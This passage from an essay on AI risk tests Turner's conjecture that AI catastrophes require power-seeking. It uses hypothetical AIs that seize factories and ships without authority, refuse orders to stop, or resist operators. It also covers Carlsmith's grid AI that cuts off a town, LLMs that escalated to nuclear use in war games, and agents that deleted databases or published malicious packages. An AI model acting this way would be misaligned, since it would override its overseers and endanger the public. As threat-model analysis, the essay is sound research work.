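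Now suppose the AI secures the means itself, obtaining factories, raw materials and ships, or getting people to provide them, without the authority to do so. Russell (2022) warns in *If We Succeed* that machines with fixed objectives may take pre-emptive steps to ensure they achieve them. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. This is close to the broad meaning of power, but the AI also seeks power under the narrower test, because it has acquired resources that would serve many other goals.

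If people had blocked those acquisitions, the AI would have had a recipe but no catalyst. It sought the factories and ships because they served its goal. If the work took years, the AI would probably also have to overcome navies, courts and banks that tried to stop it.

In an intermediate case, people have already put the AI in charge of a fleet that treats the ocean with lye, and the AI loads the catalyst instead. It would be misusing power it was given, without gaining any more, much like the AI that cut off town B with a switch it was supposed to control. If the AI found a supplier it could pay from its existing budget, the critic could use this case too, until someone ordered the ships home and the AI refused.

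### Why a far-sighted agent might spare the environment

A defender of the conjecture can reply that an AI clever enough to treat an ocean would also see the value of a working planet. An agent has a reason to preserve whatever it depends on, even if nobody has told it to care.

A forest shows how this works. Suppose that the trees grow by a fraction g at each step and that timber is always worth the same to the agent. A unit of timber brings a reward of 1 if the agent fells it now. If the agent waits a step, it can fell 1 + g, which it values today at γ(1 + g), where γ is the discount rate from the formula for power. Waiting pays if γ(1 + g) is greater than 1, or equivalently if

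g > (1 − γ)/γ

With a γ of 0.99, the forest has to grow by only about 1% a step to be worth keeping. With a γ of 0.9 it has to grow by about 11%, and with a γ of 0.5 it has to double each step. Growth usually slows as a forest fills up, so a patient agent thins the trees until growth just meets this threshold, then harvests only the new growth. If growth never meets the threshold, the agent fells everything. The mathematician Colin Clark made this argument about whaling in 1973. He showed that even a sole owner of all the whales, with no competitors, could make the most money by killing them all if they bred slowly enough.

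So the defender's reply fails when the agent has a short horizon. This helps critics less than it seems to, because Turner defines an unaligned goal only in terms of Blackwell-optimal policies. As γ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero, so a fully patient agent that needs timber will spare any forest that regrows at all. Impatience could lead real systems to fell the whole forest, but that danger is marginal to Turner's claim.

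The reply also fails if the goal ends early. Suppose a lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. An agent that wants the largest total catch over twelve months should take 50 tonnes a month for eleven months and all 100 in the last, for a total of 650. Emptying the lake at once would yield only 100. The agent therefore conserves the fish until the last month and then destroys them, because later catches don't count toward its goal. "Reverse ocean acidification" can work the same way. If the AI's goal is complete once the sea reaches a certain acidity, the AI has no further reason to preserve the planet or itself.

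The remaining condition is that the agent does not need what living things need. Computers run without oxygen, and a metal machine may last longer without it. An AI that had to keep the acidity right forever would protect its sensors and power supply, but not necessarily the oxygen people breathe.

Computers depend on people who repair power stations and make spare parts, so a far-sighted AI with a continuing goal would keep people alive until it could do without them. If it built its own industry to replace them, it would be seeking power. It would not need to do this if people had already handed over an industry that ran without them. A goal that ends early avoids this difficulty because the AI does not need to keep running after it succeeds, which makes this the best of the three conditions for a critic.

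In another of Russell's examples, harm to people serves the goal more directly. Wells reports it in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* A climate-control system has to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and it works out that the easiest way is to get rid of all human beings. If its designers forbid killing, it might convince people to have fewer children, which would eventually have the same result.

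This case seems to give an AI with no "evil" goal a reason other than power to harm people very badly, which Turner said was missing. The system would harm people because they produce carbon dioxide, whether or not they compete with it for control. The motive is a good counterexample to the claim about agents, but acting on it would probably require power. Killing everyone against their resistance would take a great deal of power, and persuading everyone to stop having children would take enormous influence.

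### Experiments with harvests and limits

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small version of the forest, a grid where an agent earned reward by chopping trees. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, and very slowly when none were. The agent learned as it acted in a world that never reset, and the researchers ran 256 copies of that world at once. The best policy was to chop fewer trees when they were scarce.

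At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually 10 trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose, but then it chopped down the last trees in most of the copies and got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually the agent learned to leave the trees alone when only one to three remained, and the forest recovered. By the end it held back when there were six or fewer trees and chopped readily when there were seven or more.

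In further runs, Shah and colleagues set the regrowth rate of an empty forest to zero. The agent still wiped out the trees, and they could not grow back regardless of what it learned afterward.

The agent stayed in one environment, although Thorstad describes it as having learned to chop in tree-rich environments and then caused deforestation in novel ones. As it became more skilled, it changed the environment it was learning in, which makes the case a closer parallel to an AI that acts on a single planet. While the agent was clumsy, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both required more chopping, so its experience gave it no reason to prefer one to the other.

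This is good evidence that a learning system can do irreversible damage using only the tool it was given, in effect an axe. It is not a counterexample to the conjecture, because the agent's policy was bad by the measure of its own reward. The optimal policy would have saved the trees, as expected from the argument about far-sighted agents.

Shah and colleagues found a related problem in another grid, where an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced the grid without monsters, stopped collecting unneeded shields. Longer training solved the problem there, but nobody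 can safely train an AI in the conditions that follow an environmental catastrophe, such as a planet without oxygen.

Language models, by contrast, start with a great deal of knowledge about forests and fish. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they use it. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model shared a lake like the one above. Each month the agents chose how much to catch and then discussed it, and the fishery collapsed if too few fish remained. The researchers ran similar tests with a shared pasture and with pollution. All but the most capable models failed to keep the resource going, and even the best did so less than 54% of the time.

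Communication between the agents helped a lot, and so did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The prompt's effect suggests that the weaker models had not worked out the group's effect on the lake. However, GovSim is partly a test of cooperation, and Turner excludes disasters caused by many agents together, so a collapse among five fishers is weak evidence of what one AI in charge of the lake would do.

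*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on long sequences of simple decisions with no other agents involved. The tasks included harvesting a renewable resource and keeping a quantity near a target. Managing ocean acidity is like the second task, because too much correction is as bad as too little. The models often behaved sensibly at first, then began maximising a quantity they were supposed to hold steady, or pursued one objective and neglected the others. They usually did not recover after this happened. The failures were most common when several objectives competed.

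AI companies have since replaced the models in both experiments with much stronger ones, so the failure rates are out of date. Pihlakas and colleagues' more interesting finding is that the failures came after a run of good behaviour, so many of these models would have passed a short test.

Thorstad doubts that such errors would grow into catastrophes. He argues that designers once had to reduce a goal to a crude formula, whereas language models understand much of what people mean. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects systems to misgeneralise less as their training covers more kinds of situation.

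His point weakens the simplest version of the ocean story, which requires an AI that cannot see why anyone would mind losing the oxygen. But one model's answer to a question is weak evidence about how it would act over thousands of steps, and the *BioBlue* models could also often do the task correctly at first. Understanding what people want also does not give an AI the goal of fulfilling it.

### A human precedent

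People have already caused global damage with a product that met a narrow specification. In 1928, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors were looking for a replacement that was neither toxic nor flammable, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) met both requirements extremely well.

The chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years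 later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which led to a phase-out of CFCs.

At the peak of production, manufacturers made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. At that rate, making the amount of catalyst in the ocean estimate would take 36 years, so ordinary commerce can deliver a chemical on roughly that scale without anyone planning to treat the whole planet.

The CFC episode also bears on an objection from the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) reports his view that scenarios like Russell's need people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to grasp what people meant. The people who released CFCs were not idiots, and they tested them for the dangers they had in mind, but damage to the ozone layer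 was not among those. Nobody gave CFCs control of anything, either. Pinker's objection works better against scenarios where an AI seizes factories than against those where people follow an AI's advice.

A defender of the conjecture could answer that commercial scale is a form of power. CFC producers used their profits to build more factories, and a firm with only one plant could not have damaged the ozone layer. On this view, the incentive to gain resources explains the harm.

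CFCs could have spread without making their producers more powerful. A charity that gave away the same quantity would have grown poorer but damaged the ozone layer just as much, because the damage depended on how much gas people released. The law and the customers also allowed the producers' sales to grow, so that growth falls within granted power. Profit does explain why so many firms made CFCs, and an AI that ran a business would have the same incentive to expand.

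Power played a larger role after 1974, when producers used their resources to argue against regulation. Their resistance to correction contributed to the ozone loss of those years.

CFCs are an imperfect precedent. Many firms made them, so no single agent was pursuing an optimal policy. People also kept enough control to stop making them, which is why the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The ozone damage was not a catastrophe by Turner's definition, and the recovery supports his claim that people who keep control of the future can recover from most setbacks.

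### The verdict on each version

If people release the remedy on the AI's advice, the case is a counterexample to the universal reading of the conjecture and to Collman's narrower version of it, provided that the AI did not hide what it knew to get its way and that people cannot recover from the damage. An AI that aims only to write the best-scoring proposal can meet the first condition. Losing a quarter of the oxygen, as in Russell's example, may not meet the second through its effect on breathing, but a dead ocean might, and a somewhat worse reaction certainly would. The case also gives some support to the critic of the counterfactual reading, since removing the AI's incentive to gain power would not change its advice. It does not affect the majority reading, which depends on how often a badly specified goal would lead to such advice and how often people would follow it.

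If the AI acquires the means itself, the case supports Turner's link between catastrophe and power-seeking. The side effect kills people, but only because the AI acquired factories and ships to serve its goal. For the case to count against Turner, the critic must suppose that people had already given the AI a fleet and the supplies to fill it, and that they never told it to stop.

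## Grave errors by an AI in charge of critical systems

People who put an AI in charge of a power grid or an air-defence network give it the means to do great harm, so a critic of the conjecture doesn't have to explain how the AI got those means. Turner gives the example of an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war, and he treats this as a blunder.

Carlsmith's grid AI leaves town B without electricity during certain storms because its flawed objective rewards doing so, not because it makes a mistake. Like an AI that makes a grave error, it uses only the controls that people gave it, but it is a more serious problem for Turner if the harm can grow large enough.

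### Telling a mistake from a flawed goal

One way to tell whether a harm came from an AI's error or from its goal is to imagine that the AI has the same goal but knows everything relevant and makes no mistakes. If the harm disappears, it came from an error. An AI that could foresee the nuclear war would run the grid differently, because a war would wreck the grid and almost anything the AI might want from it. Carlsmith's AI would still leave town B without electricity, so that harm came from its goal.

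Carlsmith compares a failure of competence to a nuclear plant melting down and a flawed objective to a heat-seeking missile chasing the wrong target. He admits that he has no rigorous way to distinguish the two, and they could be hard to tell apart in a real control room. An AI might cut off power to a town because its objective ignores the town, or because it wrongly believes that the town has its own generators. The record of switches would look the same in both cases. Engineers could try telling the AI that the generators don't exist. If it then restored the supply, its belief was probably at fault.

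The conjecture covers only optimal policies, so a pure error like the grid disaster doesn't refute it. But removing every incentive to seek power would not prevent such errors, and some researchers expect many of the failures of capable AIs to be incoherent mistakes.

Between a blunder and a plainly harmful goal lies the calculated gamble. Suppose a grid AI earns a reward of r each day and can earn slightly more, r + e, by neglecting the backup supply of a missile-warning station. The neglect brings a chance p each day of a war that ends all further reward. With the discount rate γ used earlier, the careful policy is worth r/(1 − γ) and the gamble is worth (r + e)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The gamble is therefore better if

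e/r > pγ/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a one in 100,000 chance of war each day, the AI should take the gamble if it raises the reward by as little as 0.1%. War would break out after about 270 years on average. This case supports the critic's argument better than a blunder does, because the AI has made no mistake, does not value harm and has gained no power.

However, like felling a whole forest, the gamble is worthwhile only for an agent that heavily discounts future rewards, because the extra reward needed to justify it grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The critic would again have to assume that the AI's goal ends early, such as keeping costs down for a single winter.

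### From a blackout to a war

Turner doesn't explain how a mismanaged grid would lead to war. One plausible chain has six links.

| Link | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| An AI controls electricity across a region | Granted power |
| Its error sets off a cascade of failures | Granted power and a grid with little slack |
| The blackout disables or confuses a warning or communications site | Human error in designing the backups |
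| Officers or leaders mistake this for an attack | Human error, which is more likely in a crisis |
| They launch before they can check | An arsenal ready to fire within minutes |
| The other side fires back | A second arsenal and a human decision to use it |

The AI does not need to gain anything at any point. The first two links in the causal chain depend on its control of the grid, and the rest depend on people and their weapons.

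The first two links have a precedent in ordinary software. On 14 August 2003, a fault silently disabled the alarm system in an Ohio utility's control room at 2.14 p.m. Between 3.05 and 3.41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down, and for much of that time the operators did not realise how serious the problem was. Another major line failed just before 4.06, and within about eight minutes the failures had spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, some of them for days. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York City to it.

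No war followed, but an earlier blackout came closer to the third and fourth links. The United States had sensors near cities and military bases to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. When much of the north-east lost power in November 1965, the sensors there should have registered as out of service. Alan Phillips, a doctor who collected accounts of nuclear mishaps, reports that faulty circuits made two of them signal explosions instead, and that a federal emergency command centre went on full alert.

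In 1961, the American bomber command lost contact with both its warning headquarters and a radar base in Greenland. An attack could have explained this, so bomber crews prepared to take off. A bomber already flying near Greenland reached the base by radio, which helped show that there had been no attack. Contact had been lost because a motor overheated at a single telephone relay station in Colorado.

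Leaders could also mistake the blackout itself for an attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack", which included attacks on civilian infrastructure. If an AI's error looked like foreign sabotage, the third link would not be necessary.

The likelihood of the whole chain depends heavily on when the AI's error happens. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last four links has a one in ten chance of following from the one before. One large blackout in 10,000 would then end in nuclear war. If the same error happened during a crisis, with forces on alert and leaders expecting an attack, the chance at each link might be one in two, and one blackout in sixteen would end in nuclear war.

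### False alarms and the people who stopped them

Warning systems have already given false reports of nuclear attacks. On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radar stations, found no missiles and dismissed the warning after about six minutes.

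Early on 3 June 1980, displays at the bomber command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then about 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing and did not match those at other command posts, and the sensors showed no missiles, so officers concluded that the attack was not real. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a 46-cent computer chip.

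The best-known case occurred just after midnight on 26 September 1983 at a Soviet command centre near Moscow. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

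Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but he controlled the report that went to people who could. All three episodes began near the end of the chain, without a blackout to trigger them, and they stopped there because people checked the warning against another source of evidence.

An AI that combined satellite and radar data into one assessment might remove the safeguard of checking one source against the other. If the AI made an error, officers who looked for a second source might find only the AI's interpretation of that source. The error could have serious consequences even if the AI had very little formal authority and no control of weapons.

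### Harm by doing nothing

Alarm software in Ohio contributed to the 2003 blackout because it issued no alerts, and the operators relied on it to learn when a line failed. The software took no action that anyone could have blocked.

In a comment, Pattern describes the same kind of harm on a much larger scale. An asteroid-defence AI whose goal was to do nothing could fulfil that goal by letting a large asteroid through.

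This case meets all three conditions for a counterexample to Collman's narrower version of the conjecture. The AI does not value harm, it follows the only optimal policy for its goal, which is inaction, and it neither gains power nor tries to keep any. It also does well on the five earlier questions, because there is no gain in power to block and the AI would let anyone switch it off or replace it.

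Turner's definitions concern how a policy affects people, and if people have come to depend on an asteroid defence system, a policy of leaving it idle affects them enormously. It would be odd to call this harmless, just as it would be odd to call a sprinkler system's failure harmless during a fire. A defender could answer that the asteroid causes the catastrophe and the AI merely fails to prevent it, which is a reasonable point about blame but doesn't change how the policy affects people.

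A better objection is that nobody would install such a system, because an AI that never did anything would fail its first test. The example therefore carries little weight if the question is which goals people are likely to give an AI.

The critic can describe a less obvious version of the failure. Suppose designers train a defence AI to avoid expensive false alarms, and no real asteroid appears in its training. The AI might track objects well and pass every drill, yet still have a goal that favours waiting when the evidence is uncertain. Its operators could not learn much from experience, because asteroids a kilometre across strike the Earth only about once every half a million years. The harm would still come from inaction, but the AI would be following a goal that people might plausibly choose.

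### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces have begun to use language models for planning and analysis, so the models could end up in the middle of the decision-making chain. Researchers have tested how the models act in the role of leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which eight copies of one language model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote down its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, without telling them that the world was simulated. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

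In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to reduce escalation in a similar game that started in peacetime. They used Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes.

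They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One model in one scenario is weak support for that conclusion, especially since some escalation remained in every version. But the temperature result does help separate errors from goals. If reducing randomness halves the escalation, much of it probably did not come from a stable goal.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side knew about the accident.

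Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step (a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

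These two wars resemble Turner's grid example because a random error caused the last step of the escalation. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen to escalate most of the way. It was also trying to avoid defeat in a contest over territory, as the game required, which gave it a reason to gain or keep power for the state it led. Payne's games are therefore weak evidence for catastrophe without power-seeking. If anything, the effect of the deadlines fits Turner's view, since the model became much more dangerous when it was about to lose.

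A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), reports less alarming results. The researchers asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to every model five times.

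Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22%. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference need not be bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

The gap between Jensen's 2% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. Differences in study design probably explain the rest of the gap. Payne's models could win or lose against an opponent that retaliated, while Jensen's answered a single multiple-choice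 question.

Jensen and colleagues' most useful result for distinguishing errors from goals is how often a model's answers to the same escalation prompt varied. All five answers matched in only 43% of cases, although only the order of the options changed. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear answers. Such an adviser is dangerous because it is unreliable, which is the kind of case Turner describes. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

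Games like these can show that a deadline or a change of country alters a model's behaviour, but not how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. Companies have also released stronger models since.

### Who controls the launch

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France extended their commitment to actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle of human control in November 2024.

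These commitments, if governments keep them, rule out the simplest scenario, in which an AI fires the missiles itself. They do much less to prevent a blackout from leading to war, because people already make the final decisions in that scenario. They also don't apply to power grids.

The value of human control depends on what the person in control can find out in the time available. Petrov had a reason to distrust his satellites, and he could compare them with radar. Rivera and colleagues warn that decision-makers might rely so heavily on an AI adviser that they carry out its proposals with minimal deliberation, which would in effect put the AI in charge. A government could let this happen without formally breaking its commitment to human control.

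### Pure malfunctions and a state of vulnerability

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give a general account of such disasters. They argue that losing control of an AI takes both a "state of vulnerability" and a malfunction that sets it off. In a state of vulnerability, an advanced AI has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. They compare the vulnerability to explosives already wired up and the malfunction to the spark.

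Malfunctions include misalignment and what Stix and colleagues call "pure malfunctions", where the AI stops working as intended for some other reason. In their example of a pure malfunction, users asked GPT-3, an early language model, about "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string of letters that had hardly appeared in its training, and it explained the word "distribute" instead.

Vulnerability can also arise in two ways. People may give an AI too much access, perhaps because competitors are doing so, or the AI may get around its restrictions and gain that access itself. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of case.

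| | Pure malfunction | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| People gave the AI its access | Turner's mismanaged grid | Carlsmith's towns A and B |
| The AI acquired the access | An AI takes extra access for its task, then breaks down | A takeover by a paperclip maximiser |

Only the last case clearly fits Turner's conjecture. In the bottom left, the harm depends on power the AI gained, but the breakdown does not serve the AI's goal. A policy that limited power gains would still help there. In the top row, such a policy would do nothing unless it also covered the access people chose to give the AI.

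Stix and colleagues also argue that a society in a state of vulnerability should expect to lose control eventually. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove that a pure malfunction would never happen. They acknowledge that strong safeguards might hold the danger off indefinitely.

The argument treats a possible malfunction as practically certain without enough support. If the chance of a disastrous malfunction stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 63%, and it would keep rising towards certainty after that. But if engineers halved the annual chance every year, starting from 1%, the total chance would never exceed 2%. The likelihood of disaster therefore depends on how quickly safety improves compared with how quickly people give AI more access.

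Most malfunctions are harmless. If a model running a power grid gave the wrong definition of a word, for example, the error might have no effect on the grid. To cause a catastrophe, an error has to push the system in a damaging direction and get past every safeguard. A pure malfunction gets past those safeguards only by chance, whereas a misaligned AI might look for a way around them.

### Having power and seeking it

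Causing any harm requires some power, and an AI with no control over a grid could not black out a continent. A defender of the conjecture might therefore say that all these cases rely on power. But if merely having power were enough to confirm the conjecture, no catastrophe could count against it.

A good way to judge whether the AI sought power is to ask how it came to have it. An AI that encouraged engineers to depend on it, so that they gradually gave up manual control, would have gained influence they did not knowingly grant. But if a utility handed over its switches to save money, and the AI did nothing to bring that about, then any power-seeking was by humans.

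Carlsmith gives another reason to treat the two differently. An AI that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people intervene. AI agents have deleted databases that they had permission to edit, and the damage was usually limited to those databases.

A trading disaster at the American firm Knight Capital shows the limit with simpler software. On 1 August 2012, the firm had new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held an old program, which incoming orders reactivated when the market opened. While handling 212 customer orders, the program made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Its staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers.

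The program could only trade shares through Knight's accounts. It could not open accounts elsewhere, copy itself to another firm or stop the staff from shutting it down. The loss nearly destroyed Knight, which needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year, but much of the money went to other traders and the stock market survived. The damage was limited partly by luck, since Knight had no adequate controls to stop orders once they exceeded its own financial limits, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator.

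The power granted to an AI limits the damage less reliably when an error can set off something larger. Knight's program spent Knight's own money. The grid AI in Turner's example controls only switches, but the destruction comes from missiles that other people built and keep ready. An audit of the AI's permissions would not list those missiles.

The same arrangement could make Carlsmith's AI a much stronger counterexample. Suppose its flawed objective ignores a missile-warning station instead of town B, and cutting off the station leads to war. If operators had days to restore the supply, resisting them might best serve the AI's goal, and the case would again involve power-seeking. But a missile can travel between continents in about half an hour. If the war began before anyone traced the fault, the AI would have had no correction to resist.

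## Accidental release of pathogens, malware and other hazards that spread

Knight Capital's faulty program could lose only the money in Knight's accounts, but the harm from a virus that escapes from a laboratory can keep growing, because each person who catches it can infect others. An AI would therefore need only enough access to cause the first infection to start an outbreak. It would not have to control the places where the disease then spread, and switching off the AI would not stop the spread.

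Hazards that spread are a partial challenge to Carlsmith's argument that an AI that doesn't seek power can do only limited harm. He concludes that it is hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it threatened humanity's survival. But when a hazard spreads, the harm can grow far beyond what the AI could do with its own power. Even if the AI let people correct it at once, they would still have to deal with the hazard.

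### How a small release grows

Suppose each case of a disease causes two more five days later. Starting from one case, there are 2^n new cases in the nth generation, so the twentieth generation, on day 100, has about a million. On day 165 the formula gives 8.6 billion new cases, more than the number of people alive. Growth has to slow before then because the disease runs out of people to infect.

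The result depends heavily on how many people each case infects.

| New cases caused by each case | New cases in the twentieth generation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,048,576 |
| 1.5 | 3,325 |
| 1.2 | 38 |
| 0.9 | Fewer than one, on average |

With an average of 0.9, the outbreak dies out after about ten cases in all.

Early detection matters as much. Suppose tracing and isolating patients cuts the average number of people each patient infects from 2 to 0.7. Every five days of delay in starting these measures roughly doubles the total number of cases. The outbreak ends after about 280 cases if health officials start on day 30, about 4,400 if they start on day 50, and about 4.5 million if they start on day 100.

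A single infection may also die out before it causes an epidemic. If each patient infects two people on average and the number varies only by chance, about one outbreak in five dies out without intervention. With the same average but as much variation as epidemiologists estimated for SARS, which spread mostly through a few patients who infected many people, more than four in five would die out.

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, multiply in the same way, but much faster. If each generation takes five minutes, twenty generations take 100 minutes.

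### Spreading hazards and copies of the AI

Carlsmith compares power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination. In a footnote, he says that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imagined microscopic machines that turn everything around them into more of themselves) are a closer analogy, but that they too lack the relevant type of agency and intelligence. A virus can in a sense resist a vaccine by evolving to evade it, but it cannot foresee the next vaccine and prepare for it, as a capable AI could.

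An AI does not gain power when a hazard it released spreads. If a virus infects a million people, the AI that released it has no more access, resources or authority than before. If an AI released a pathogen because a weakened population would be easier to control, its motive would make the release power-seeking, whether or not the pathogen spread.

An AI that installs copies of itself on computers without permission, however, gains power, even if the copying began by accident. Each copy can use its machine to pursue the same goal, and people have to find and stop all of them.

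Other malware may or may not involve power-seeking, depending on whether the AI could use the infected machines afterwards. A worm that spreads without anyone controlling it gives the AI that wrote it no power, but one that lets the AI run commands on those machines gives it a great deal.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that nobody could control once it was running. He meant it to spread quietly across the internet and do no damage. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake a yes to keep it out, so he made it install another copy one time in seven even when the answer was yes. This was far too often, and copies piled up until many machines slowed to a halt. When Morris realised what was happening, a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the clogged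 network delayed it.

The worm is usually estimated to have infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later recalled that someone had guessed both the size of the internet and the percentage infected. Morris was willing to help once the worm was out, but this did little good. The worm spread through much of the network because of one badly chosen setting. An AI could make a similar mistake in its ordinary work if its job included writing software that spreads, for example to test a company's defences.

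The internet controlled very little in 1988, so the harm was modest. In 2017, Russian military intelligence targeted Ukraine with the NotPetya malware, which went on to disable companies around the world. A White House assessment put the cost at about $10 billion. Although NotPetya was a deliberate attack, it shows how far malware can now spread beyond its target. AI agents can already publish software themselves, and in 2026 a malicious package published by one of them ran on outside computers after a misconfigured test.

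### Escapes from laboratories

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported leaks from laboratories between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 killed someone. The real totals are probably higher. Few countries require reporting of laboratory accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* calls every earlier list incomplete.

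Most accidents go no further than the laboratory. American laboratories reported 639 releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Only 11 of those reports involved an infection, and none of the infected workers died or passed the disease on.

The 1979 anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk is among the deadliest pathogen leaks on record. Someone at a military plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran without it for several hours. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. Nobody knows the true figures, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

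Even so, the evidence for a leak is strong. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, and most had lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later. *Anthrax revisited* notes that anthrax does not pass from person to person, so the leak could not have caused a global epidemic.

In May 1977, H1N1 influenza, which had disappeared from people in 1957, appeared in north-eastern China and then spread around the world. Influenza changes constantly as it circulates, but this strain was almost identical to ones from about 1950, so it had probably been stored in a freezer in the years between. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* considers a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial the most likely origin. Dhawan and colleagues add that many samples were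 sensitive to temperature, which is a sign of vaccine research.

Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been an accident, and *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* maintains that nobody has confirmed the escape theories. The genetic evidence leaves little doubt that the virus had been stored, but it doesn't identify a laboratory or show whether the virus escaped by accident or spread from a trial in which people were deliberately given it. Either way, this is the best precedent for a global epidemic that began with research and involved nobody seeking power. The disease was mild, largely because older people already had some immunity.

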